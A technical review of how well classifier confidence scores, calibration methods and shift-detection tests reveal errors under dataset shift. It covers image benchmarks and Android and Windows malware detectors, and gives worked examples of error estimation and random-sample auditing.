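In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether the maximum softmax probability separates wrong verdicts from correct ones. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97 for handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10, 0.87 for CIFAR-100 and 0.82 for film reviews. The probabilities were misleading at face value, since the CIFAR-10 network's wrong verdicts had an average confidence of 80%, but they were still useful for ranking verdicts.

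They also warned that AUROC can make a confidence score look better than it is when errors are rare. The digit classifier was wrong 1.7% of the time, and its confidence score had an AUROC of 0.97 but an average precision of 48%, so an analyst reviewing the least confident verdicts would have found many that were correct.

A separate test checked whether confidence reveals unfamiliar text, using a program trained on the Wall Street Journal to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program's confidence distinguished words in tweets from words in the newspaper with an AUROC of 0.80. For blog posts, whose style is closer to the newspaper's, the AUROC was only 0.61, and the program's average confidence on them was 93%.

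### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of confidence methods under shift. For images, they used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to each test set at five intensities. They also rotated and moved handwritten digits, and tested classifiers for news posts, ad clicks and bacterial DNA.

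"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. Every method was tuned on unshifted data.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger, with every method tested. The table gives expected calibration error in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered test sets exceeded.

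| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

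Temperature scaling worked well on CIFAR-10 while the distortions were mild. The lower quartile of its calibration error was 2.2 points, but the upper quartile was 18. Stronger distortions make the network more overconfident, so a temperature fitted to the validation set becomes too low.

Ensembles did best on both image datasets, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain the result, because doubling the number of filters (the units that detect visual patterns) in a single network didn't improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion.

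The ad-click classifier resembles a malware detector more than the image classifiers do. It has two classes of unequal size, with clicks making up about 25% of the examples, and most of its features are categorical. Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones, to roughly imitate categories that appear and disappear over time. In this test, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, and ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network. Ensembles still had the best Brier scores until about 60% of the values were random, after which dropout had better scores.

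Variational inference worked best on strongly shifted digits, but it was hard to train on larger problems and failed on the ad data. Variational inference on the last layer alone, which Li and colleagues used in one of their malware detectors, did little or no better than an ordinary network on shifted images.

Two of the experiments used classes absent from the training data. In one, a classifier trained on ten news topics was tested on posts about ten other topics. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about these than about posts on the trained topics, and temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty.

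The DNA classifier was trained on ten kinds of bacteria and tested on a mixture of these and 60 unknown kinds, so every prediction for an unknown kind was wrong. Even with the best method, more than a third of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were wrong. That share depends on how many unknown bacteria are in the mixture, but these are silent failures that an abstention rule should prevent.

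### Calibration of newer pretrained networks

Developers now build many image classifiers by taking a network already trained on a very large collection of images and training it further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three of these newer networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs on ImageNet. They found that the newer ones were underconfident, the opposite fault from the networks Guo and colleagues studied. ConvNeXt classified about 86.2% of the images correctly, but its calibration error was 9.4 points, which puts its average confidence at roughly 77%.

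The researchers then applied 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. As severity increased, calibration error rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. It fell because the newer networks had been underconfident before corruption, and corruption lowered their accuracy more than their confidence. For example, if corruption lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 70% and its average confidence from 77% to 68%, the gap between them shrinks from 9 points to 2.

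This also explains how temperature scaling can make calibration worse. On clean images, it would raise the confidence of such a network to about 86%. If confidence then fell by the same 9 points under corruption, it would be 77%, which is 7 points too high. EVA behaved this way. Temperature scaling increased its calibration error by 1.8 points at the fourth level of corruption and 3.4 points at the fifth.

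When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, the new pattern disappeared, and calibration error again rose with classification error under corruption. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from how the networks were trained, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. The amount of pretraining can't fully explain this, because one of the older networks, a vision transformer, had also been pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet.

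Artificial corruption may not represent real changes well, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts. These included new hospital scanners, other countries and different patient groups. Models fine-tuned from general-purpose pretrained networks were better calibrated after the shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of the correction used. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further.

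Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for a single model was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the validation set and then fit the temperature as usual. The added pictures amounted to about a tenth of the set's original size. This improved calibration on shifted data even for X-rays and tissue samples, presumably because the extra pictures raise the temperature. It often made calibration worse on ordinary data, and it did not help ensembles. The best approach for ensembles was to fit a temperature to each member on ordinary validation data before averaging.

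Changes to training also improved calibration in models that received no later correction. Label smoothing trains a network to give the true class a probability of about 95% instead of 100%, and entropy regularisation penalises very certain predictions. Together they halved the calibration error on two of the shifted tasks.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks, without fine-tuning, on satellite images with artificial clouds. Temperature scaling helped on clear images, but under heavy cloud it raised the average calibration error from 40.0 to 40.3 points for networks pretrained on satellite data and from 24.1 to 25.1 for general-purpose ones. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a new correction that also uses only unshifted validation data. At the strongest level of corruption, the correction had the lowest or tied for the lowest calibration error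 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its advantage in negative log-likelihood was less consistent.

### Ranking errors under shift

Better calibration doesn't necessarily help an analyst find wrong verdicts. Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention, in which a classifier withholds its verdict when it is unsure, on artificial two-dimensional data and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The gap between actual and ideal abstention grew with the severity of the shift. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence scores to improve calibration, did not close the gap.

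*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurements of ranking. It used 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, of which 75 were artificial corruptions, one contained natural photographs that are hard to classify, and one contained drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects. The table gives the average failure AUROC for three networks.

| Score | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet |
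|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance from class centres | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On unshifted images, the vision transformer's maximum softmax probability had a failure AUROC of 0.878, so the shifts lowered it by only about 0.025 on average. ConvNeXt's scores separated errors from correct predictions equally well, although the two types of network's calibration had changed in opposite directions in Hekler and colleagues' tests. Calibration error is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a confidence score can find.

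The two distance scores measure how unfamiliar an image is. For the vision transformer, neither score was better than chance, and one was worse than chance, meaning that it tended to rate misclassified images as more familiar than correctly classified ones. Herzog and colleagues found a similar problem with CADE on Android malware.

CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, combines the softmax probability with a more selective distance. It takes the network's internal representation of an image, just before the last layer, and removes the directions in which the training images vary most. Those directions mainly separate the classes, so the softmax probability already reflects them. CANARY then uses the remaining directions to measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, counting only training images that the network classified correctly.

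CANARY's gains over the softmax probability are small (at most 0.009 in the table) but reliable. Across five networks, its failure AUROC was at least as high in 379 of 385 cases and lower by no more than 0.0002 in the other six. CANARY can't detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class in every respect.

The error rate among accepted verdicts can rise even when the failure AUROC stays the same. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct verdicts and 30% of wrong ones, which corresponds to a failure AUROC of about 0.83. If 20% of all verdicts are wrong, 9% of the accepted ones are wrong. If a shift raises the overall error rate to 60% and the threshold still accepts the same shares, 36% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, about four times the earlier rate.

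Most of these tests also measure how well confidence scores rank predictions within one shifted dataset at a time. A deployed classifier receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it can assign higher confidence to errors on unfamiliar inputs than to correct classifications of familiar ones. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) uses mixed test sets for this reason.

### How far the results apply to security

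Temperature scaling probably fails in security too, since it failed under shifts that nobody had designed to fool the classifier. The good ranking results are less likely to carry over. Blur doesn't depend on the network's output, whereas an attacker can test a file against a detector and keep changing it. Suppose each new variant has a 2% chance of passing as benign with high confidence. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 variants has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes this way. The attacker then releases only that variant, so analysts never see the low-confidence errors that would have made the ranking look good.

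The nearest equivalent among the image tests is ImageNet-A, the set of hard natural photographs. Its creators selected 7,500 images that ResNet-50, an older network, misclassified. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, calibration on these images was much worse for the older networks, including ResNet-50, while ConvNeXt's calibration improved slightly. But the creators had not used ConvNeXt to select the images. An attacker with access to a detector would select files which that detector misclassifies, so the ResNet-50 result is more relevant.

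New malware families add unfamiliar members to an existing class. Two of Roschewitz and colleagues' tasks have this structure, since the class "dog", for example, contains different breeds in training and testing. Pretraining and ensembles improved calibration there too, but the study did not measure ranking. Most malware detectors described so far learn from app features without large-scale pretraining, so they may behave more like the models trained from scratch. Ensembles also lost their calibration advantage on the ad-click data, which is a further reason for caution.

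Security classifiers also make errors much less often than image classifiers do on heavily corrupted images. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 verdicts, its failure AUROC is 0.85, and the scores for correct and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width. If half the verdicts are wrong, as can happen under strong corruption, analysts who start with the least confident verdicts must review about 2,860 to find half the errors, and 88% of those they review are errors. If only 100 verdicts are wrong, they must review about 760 to find 50 errors, so only about 7% of those they review are errors.

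Label quality affects the measured failure AUROC. The image datasets have fairly reliable labels, and "dog" is still the right label for a corrupted photograph of a dog. In malware data, as in the time-ordered replays, when the classifier misses a malicious file that the antivirus engines also miss, its verdict counts as correct. If the classifier was confident in that verdict, failure AUROC will be too high.

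The text results are the weakest basis for conclusions about current systems. Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Ovadia and colleagues, both used small networks that sorted posts by topic or reviews by sentiment. Classifiers that screen requests to a language model today are usually much larger pretrained networks, and users can rephrase a refused request as often as they like.

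## Estimating failure from a whole batch of inputs

A company can also use all the scores from a week or a month to look for a rise in the overall error rate, even if it can't tell from them which verdicts are wrong.

A change in the inputs does not always lower accuracy. Suppose half of all benign Android apps adopt a new advertising library. A statistical test on the inputs will detect the change, but if the malware detector gives no weight to the new features, its error rate stays the same. By contrast, a new malware family that imitates ordinary benign apps, as in the worst case described earlier, can get past the detector while the distribution of inputs hardly changes.

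### Average thresholded confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new files. This is right only if the classifier is calibrated on those files, which is uncommon after a shift. Difference of confidences, a method that Devin Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from the known accuracy on validation files and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

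$$\text{estimated accuracy}_t = \text{accuracy}_s - (\text{confidence}_s - \text{confidence}_t)$$

The formula assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point that average confidence falls. In the earlier example, the network's average confidence falls 9 points, from 77% to 68%, so the formula lowers its accuracy from 86% to an estimated 77%. Its actual accuracy is 70%, so the estimate is 7 points too high.

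Garg and colleagues count files instead of averaging scores. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps. The first finds the threshold $\tau$ at which the share of validation files with a confidence $c(x)$ below $\tau$ equals the error rate on those files:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbf{1}\{c(x)<\tau\}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{verdict} \neq y\}\right]$$

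The second step keeps this threshold and takes the share of new files below it as the estimated error rate:

$$\text{estimated error}_t = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathbf{1}\{c(x)<\tau\}\right]$$

In the earlier example of ten predictions, two verdicts are wrong, so the threshold must lie between 0.65 and 0.75 to leave two files, 9 and 10, below it. The threshold misjudges file 9, whose verdict is right, and file 4, whose wrong verdict is above the threshold, but these two mistakes cancel out in the count. On new data, the estimate is correct if the number of right verdicts below the threshold still equals the number of wrong verdicts above it. Temperature scaling does not change the estimate for a two-class detector, because it keeps the files in the same order of confidence.

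Suppose a company's detector misclassifies 2% of 10,000 validation files. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets its threshold so that the same share of validation files falls below it, which here means 200 files with a confidence below 0.83. The next month, 900 of 10,000 new files fall below 0.83, so ATC estimates an error rate of 9%. This gives the company a good reason to pay for labels.

In another month, 700 of the 10,000 files belong to a new malware family that the detector labels benign with 99% confidence. The detector also makes its usual 200 errors on the other files, so the true error rate is 9% again. Only 200 files are below the threshold, so the estimate stays at 2%. The estimate can also be too high. If the 700 files are instead copies of a new harmless program that the detector classifies correctly with 70% confidence, the estimate rises to 9% while the true error rate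 stays near 2%.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model of a classifier that has learned a shortcut. Each item has a genuine feature, which always separates the classes, and a second feature, which agrees with the label for most but not all training items. An app's market of origin could be this second feature. A linear classifier that relies on both makes errors only on items whose second feature is misleading. Suppose these items make up 10% of the training data and the classifier gets a fifth of them wrong, for an error rate of 2%. A fifth of this group, and no other items, then fall below ATC's threshold. If the group grows to 45% of the items, the error rate and the estimate both rise to 9%.

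The proof requires the items within each group to keep the same distribution. If the items with the clearest genuine signal disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy. Attackers could cause such a change by making their malware look more ordinary.

### Results on images and text

To test ATC, Garg and colleagues trained classifiers on 13 datasets and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy on shifted test sets. They used the labels of the shifted data only for this comparison. The test sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet included 95 corrupted versions, made with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Other test sets came from later years, new regions or different groups of people.

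The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, after temperature scaling. ATC uses entropy as its score here. The disagreement method trains two networks on the same data with different random choices, and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as its estimate of the error rate.

| Test sets | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
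|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, later years and single regions | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell images, other laboratory batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews, other reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

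The paper reports that ATC is two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. This holds for many of the image benchmarks, but compared with the best alternative, ATC is only about 1.6 times as accurate on the satellite images, 1.4 times as accurate on the reviews, and hardly any better on the cell images. The disagreement method does very badly on reviews, presumably because both networks start from the same pretrained language model and make the same mistakes.

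The last two rows are the most relevant to malware. Both rows have the same classes, but those in the last row contain kinds of animal absent from training, much as the malicious class comes to contain new families. Across four datasets of this type, ATC's average error was 4 to 10 points with familiar kinds and 7 to 18 points with unfamiliar ones.

A company that now has labels for earlier shifts could try to use them to correct its estimates. Garg and colleagues tested this with difference of confidences on the animal images. They fitted a line to shifts with familiar kinds of animal and applied it to shifts with unfamiliar kinds. The correction reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but uncorrected ATC had a lower error of 10.2. The relation between confidence and accuracy under one type of shift did not carry over well to the other.

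Estimation errors of a few points matter more in malware detection than they appear to in the table. A fall in recall from 95% to 50% raises the overall error rate by only 4.5 points if 10% of files are malicious, and by less than half a point if 1% are. ATC may be more precise when shifts are mild, since the averages in the table include severe ones, but an estimate that is typically off by several points could easily fail to reveal such a fall in recall.

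### The spread of predictions across classes

Networks under shift often assign too many inputs to a few classes. In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) measured how evenly a network's predictions spread over the classes, and found that this dispersity closely followed accuracy on corrupted versions of ImageNet. They then combined dispersity and confidence in a single score. The network's probabilities form a matrix $P$ with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each of $k$ classes. The score is the nuclear norm of $P$ (the sum of its singular values) divided by the largest value that norm can take, $\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}$. The score is high when the predictions are both confident and evenly spread.

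On photographs of 200 bird species, a straight line fitted to the nuclear norm explained 99% of the variation in accuracy across corrupted test sets, compared with 73% for ATC. On ImageNet the figures were 98% and 92%. However, ATC estimates accuracy directly, while a company using the nuclear norm would first need labelled examples of shifted data to fit the line.

Uneven class proportions are another problem. The nuclear norm became unreliable when the rarest class in the test data was at most a fifth as common as the most frequent one. ATC was more stable in these cases. A collection with 10% malware is this uneven, with one malicious sample for every nine benign ones.

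If the two-class malware detector in the running example is nearly certain of every verdict and flags a share $f$ of the files, its score is close to $(\sqrt{f}+\sqrt{1-f})/\sqrt{2}$, which depends only on $f$. When the flagged share falls from 10.4% to 1.94%, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80. The drop is the same whether malware has become rarer or recall has fallen to 10.4%. Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the expected class proportions instead of an even spread, but a security company seldom knows the current share of malware.

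*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a method intended to reduce the effect of overconfidence. It turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 for each input, raises all of them to the fourth power, averages them and takes the fourth root. If the network is fairly confident overall, the method uses the ordinary softmax for the first step. Otherwise it replaces the exponential $e^z$ in the softmax with $1+z+z^2/2$, which grows more slowly and so exaggerates errors in the logits less.

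In a comparison of this score with 11 others, including ATC and the nuclear norm, nearly all did well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On PACS, where the test images are in a different style from the training images, a linear fit on this score explained 89% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 61% for the nuclear norm and 49% for ATC. Success on artificial corruption is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on natural shifts.

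These papers used images and text. A more recent test used radar, which is closer to a detector in continuous use. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that estimates based on average confidence became less accurate as the mix of predicted classes moved away from the mix in training. A method that used the training proportions as a fixed reference was less sensitive to this, with most errors below 10 percentage points. This is an improvement, but it is still too coarse to detect the falls in recall described above. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on such estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from, commonly that $p(y|x)$ stays the same.

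### Statistical tests for changed inputs

A company can also test whether the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, without estimating accuracy. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. To simulate shift, they added noise to the images, altered them to fool the classifier or removed part of one class. They ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

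Most of the methods first reduce each input to a few numbers, because direct comparisons work poorly when there are thousands of features. A two-sample test then compares the numbers for old and new inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With $K$ numbers per input, Rabanser and colleagues ran $K$ tests and raised an alarm if any p-value was at or below $0.05/K$, which limits false alarms to about 5% of unshifted samples. The probabilities from the classifier already in use were the best numbers to compare.

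Confidence can therefore help reveal a change even when it doesn't measure the damage. In the first ATC example, the share of files below 0.83 rose from 2% to 9%, a gap of 7 points. With 200 old and 200 new files, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a gap of about 14 points at the 5% level, so this gap alone would not trigger an alarm. With 10,000 files in each sample, a gap of 2 points is enough, and with a million, 0.2 points. A large security company might process that many files in a short time, and software changes constantly, so the test would raise an alarm almost every time. A tiny p-value is strong evidence of some change, but it doesn't show that the change is large or harmful.

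To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Experts label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and the company checks the original classifier's verdicts against those labels. In the advertising library example, the original classifier would classify these apps correctly, so the company could ignore the alarm. However, the check requires labels, and accuracy on the most unusual files can differ a lot from accuracy on all files.

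Reducing the inputs to a few numbers can also hide a shift completely, since many different inputs produce the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues consider this very unlikely unless someone tries to cause it, and they do not offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks. But malware authors try to produce files that a detector treats like benign ones.

### Models trained to disagree

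The Detectron, a test introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022), checks for changes that affect the classifier's verdicts. It trains additional models to agree with the original classifier on the old data but disagree with it on the new data wherever possible. If they can easily do both, the old data do not determine the verdicts on the new inputs, so the classifier is untrustworthy there.

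A company with a malware detector takes a small batch of new files and labels each one with the opposite of the detector's verdict. It adds these files to the original training data and trains another model of the same type. Each new file has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of new files, so the model gains less from contradicting the detector on all of them than from classifying one more training file correctly. The company then trains further models that concentrate on the new files where every earlier model agreed with the detector. It repeats the procedure with a batch of old files that were not in the training data, and compares the share of files in each batch on which at least one model contradicted the detector.

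Suppose the models disagree with the detector on 12 of 20 new files but only 3 of 20 old ones. The detector's classifications of the new files are then much less certain, even if its confidence on them is 99%. This is an advantage over ATC, because a network can assign high confidence to files unlike anything in its training data. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tabular data, particularly with very few new examples, sometimes only ten.

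The Detectron can still miss malware that closely imitates benign software. A model that must label thousands of benign training files as benign can't easily label near-identical new files as malicious, so disagreement stays low. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, so an unfamiliar harmless program could raise it too. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each batch requires training several new models.

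### Retraining malware classifiers after an alarm

In August 2026, *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tested whether changes in the inputs are a good signal for retraining malware classifiers. It used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. Each classifier had to distinguish one family from a fixed sample of another. The first family's apps arrived in time order in batches of 50. In each batch, the first 30 apps were available for training and the remaining 20 for testing.

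The study compared three alarms, none of which uses labels. The first draws a boundary around most of the apps in a reference batch and responds when the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it changes (a one-class support vector machine). The second groups the apps in neighbouring batches into clusters and responds when the clusters become more or less distinct. The third is a two-sample test, maximum mean discrepancy, which Rabanser and colleagues had also used. These are the results for a neural network:

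| Retraining rule | Average accuracy | Retraining avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 100% |
| Boundary alarm | 94.9% | 65% |
| Clustering alarm | 94.8% | 58% |
| Two-sample test | 93.8% | 69% |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

Following the alarms kept most of the benefit of constant retraining with well under half the work. But the study did not compare this with retraining on every third batch regardless of alarms, which would take about as much work as following the boundary alarm, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from good timing and how much from retraining often.

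The accuracies are also optimistic. The study tuned the classifiers on the test apps, describing the result as an upper bound on performance, and chose the alarm settings by their results on the same data. The task was easier to monitor than ordinary malware detection because every arriving app belonged to one known family and none was benign. In a real stream, most of the changes that an input test detects could come from benign software. Since retraining requires labels, a company could use the alarms only to decide when to obtain them.

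### Labelling a random sample

A team can instead label a random sample of files each month and count the errors. Xie and colleagues describe this as common practice, but slow and costly. In the example where ATC's estimate stayed at 2% while 9% of verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 400 files would contain about 36 errors, instead of the 8 expected at a 2% error rate. The estimated error rate would be 9%, plus or minus about 3 points.

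Recall is harder to estimate, because only the malicious files in the sample provide information about it. If 10% of files are malicious, 400 labels include about 40 malicious files. With a true recall $r$ and $n$ malicious files, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.08$$

when recall is 50%. The company would get an estimate of 50% plus or minus about 16 points. Halving this margin would take 1,600 labels.

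Such a wide margin can still be good enough for an alarm. Suppose the company investigates whenever it finds six or more missed malicious files among the 400:

| True recall | Expected misses in the sample | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2% |
| 85% | 6 | 56% |
| 50% | 20 | over 99.9% |

With this sample, the company would almost certainly detect a drop in recall to 50%, but would miss a drop to 85% nearly half the time. If only 1% of files are malicious, 400 labels include about four malicious files, and the standard error at 50% recall is 25 percentage points. The company would need 4,000 labels to estimate recall as precisely as before.

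The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the least confident verdicts would miss malware that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence. The labels also can't come from antivirus engines alone, since these may miss the same new malware.

A sudden change in the scores is a good reason for an extra audit, but the company still needs regular audits when the scores look normal.

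## Uncertainty in malware detectors on new sources, packed files and later years

Li and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether uncertainty scores can make malware detectors more reliable under dataset shift. They say earlier researchers had studied such scores for photographs, medical diagnosis and text, but not for malware. Li's team tested Android detectors on apps from another source, apps from later years and apps altered to escape detection. In a December 2025 study, Yumlembam and colleagues examined a similar question for packed Windows programs, whose code is compressed or encrypted. In both studies, accuracy fell by more than 25 percentage points on the hardest new data. The scores exposed some of the errors but missed many.

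### Twenty-four Android detectors

Li and colleagues rebuilt four published neural-network detectors. DeepDrebin uses the binary features of the Drebin feature set. MultimodalNN counts five kinds of features, such as permissions, text strings and calls to system functions, and has a separate small network for each kind. DeepDroid uses the sequence of low-level instructions in an app's code, and Droidetec uses the sequence of function calls.

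They built each detector in six versions: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, an ensemble of ten networks, and a weighted ensemble. They trained the resulting 24 detectors on 60% of the Drebin dataset, which contains 47,893 apps from before 2013, 11.6% of them malicious. On a random fifth of the same dataset, with no deliberate shift, all 24 detectors were between 98% and 99.5% accurate.

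### Apps from a malware archive

The next test used apps that the malware archive VirusShare collected in 2013. Under the labelling rule used for Drebin (malicious if at least four antivirus engines flag the app, benign if none do), 12,383 were malicious and 340 were benign. The table gives each detector's accuracy in per cent.

| Version | DeepDrebin | MultimodalNN | DeepDroid | Droidetec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
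| Ordinary network, Drebin test apps | 99.28 | 99.20 | 98.41 | 98.17 |
| Ordinary network, VirusShare | 63.96 | 69.02 | 52.85 | 59.98 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, VirusShare | 74.39 | 64.38 | 65.50 | 64.99 |
| Variational inference, VirusShare | 82.69 | 58.17 | 56.57 | 65.30 |
| Ensemble, VirusShare | 61.76 | 72.66 | 56.57 | 63.83 |
| Weighted ensemble, VirusShare | 59.49 | 61.73 | 64.11 | 62.26 |

The table omits temperature scaling because it never changes a verdict. No other method was best for every detector. Variational inference raised DeepDrebin's accuracy by 19 points but lowered MultimodalNN's by 11. The paper gives one result per detector and doesn't report how results varied across repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

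Variational inference had lowered DeepDrebin's accuracy on the Drebin test apps from 99.28% to 98.88%. A company that picked the version with the best results on past data would therefore have rejected the one that did best on the new source.

Because memory was limited, Li and colleagues cut off long apps after 700,000 instructions for DeepDroid and 100,000 function calls for Droidetec. Malicious code beyond those limits has no effect on the verdict.

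### How much of the loss comes from the class proportions

Accuracy on the two datasets is hard to compare because 97.3% of the VirusShare apps are malicious, but only 11.6% of the Drebin apps are. A program that flags every app would be more accurate on VirusShare than all 24 detectors. Some of the fall in accuracy could reflect the different share of malware.

The paper's figures are enough to separate the two effects. Besides accuracy, Li and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the mean of recall $r$ and the share $s$ of benign apps that the detector passes. For the ordinary DeepDrebin on VirusShare,

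$$0.973\,r + 0.027\,s = 0.640 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r+s}{2} = 0.776$$

Solving for the two rates gives a recall of 63.2%, down from 96.1% on Drebin, with 92.0% of benign apps passed, down from 99.7%. These rates can be used to calculate the effect each change would have had alone.

| | Drebin apps | New proportions only | New detection rates only | VirusShare apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share | 11.6% | 97.3% | 11.6% | 97.3% |
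| Recall | 96.1% | 96.1% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Benign apps passed | 99.7% | 99.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 96.2% | 88.7% | 64.0% |

The new proportions alone would have lowered accuracy by 3 points and the new detection rates alone by about 11, but together they lowered it by 35, to 64%, because the detector got worse mainly at recognising malware, and malware went from about one app in nine to nearly all of them. Accuracy would fall less on a phone, where most apps are benign, but the detector did lose a third of its recall. Variational inference also helped mainly with malware. By the same calculation, it raised DeepDrebin's recall to 82.4% and left the share of benign apps passed almost unchanged at 91.7%.

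Since recall changed, this can't be pure label shift, and a correction that assumes label shift badly underestimates the malware share. The ordinary DeepDrebin flagged about 61.7% of the VirusShare apps. Using the old recall and false positive rate, the correction formula gives a malware share of 64%, while the true share is 97%. A company that trusted the formula would also have wrongly estimated the detector's accuracy at about 97%.

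The apps came from a different source and a later year, so the test can't show what caused the new error rates. The result for benign apps is weak evidence because classifying 92% of 340 apps correctly leaves only 27 false alarms. These apps are also unusual examples of benign software, since they came from an archive of suspected malware.

### Withholding the uncertain verdicts

The ordinary DeepDrebin's confidence scores gave little sign of its errors on VirusShare. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.006 on Drebin to 0.359 on VirusShare. Its Brier score there was 0.35, close to its error rate of 0.36, which is the Brier score it would have had if it were completely certain of every verdict. Li and colleagues also found that the ordinary networks had a predictive entropy of zero, meaning complete certainty, for many of the new apps.

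Temperature scaling did not fix this, with a calibration error of 0.363 and a Brier score of 0.31. Variational inference did better, with 0.210 and 0.13, partly because it made fewer classification errors.

To test whether the scores were useful in practice, Li and colleagues discarded every verdict whose entropy was above a threshold and measured accuracy on the rest. They repeated this form of abstention for a range of thresholds. An entropy of 0.3 bits corresponds to a confidence of about 95%, and 0.9 bits to about 68%.

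The ordinary networks' accuracy hardly changed with the threshold. The ensembles helped somewhat with MultimodalNN, DeepDroid and Droidetec, especially among verdicts below 0.3 bits. Variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout did better than the ensembles with DeepDrebin.

With temperature scaling, accuracy was almost 100% at the strictest thresholds for every detector except DeepDroid, although scaling can't change how a two-class network ranks its verdicts by confidence. This is probably because a strict threshold keeps only the few apps with the most extreme logits after scaling, whereas without scaling it keeps a large group that includes many misclassified apps.

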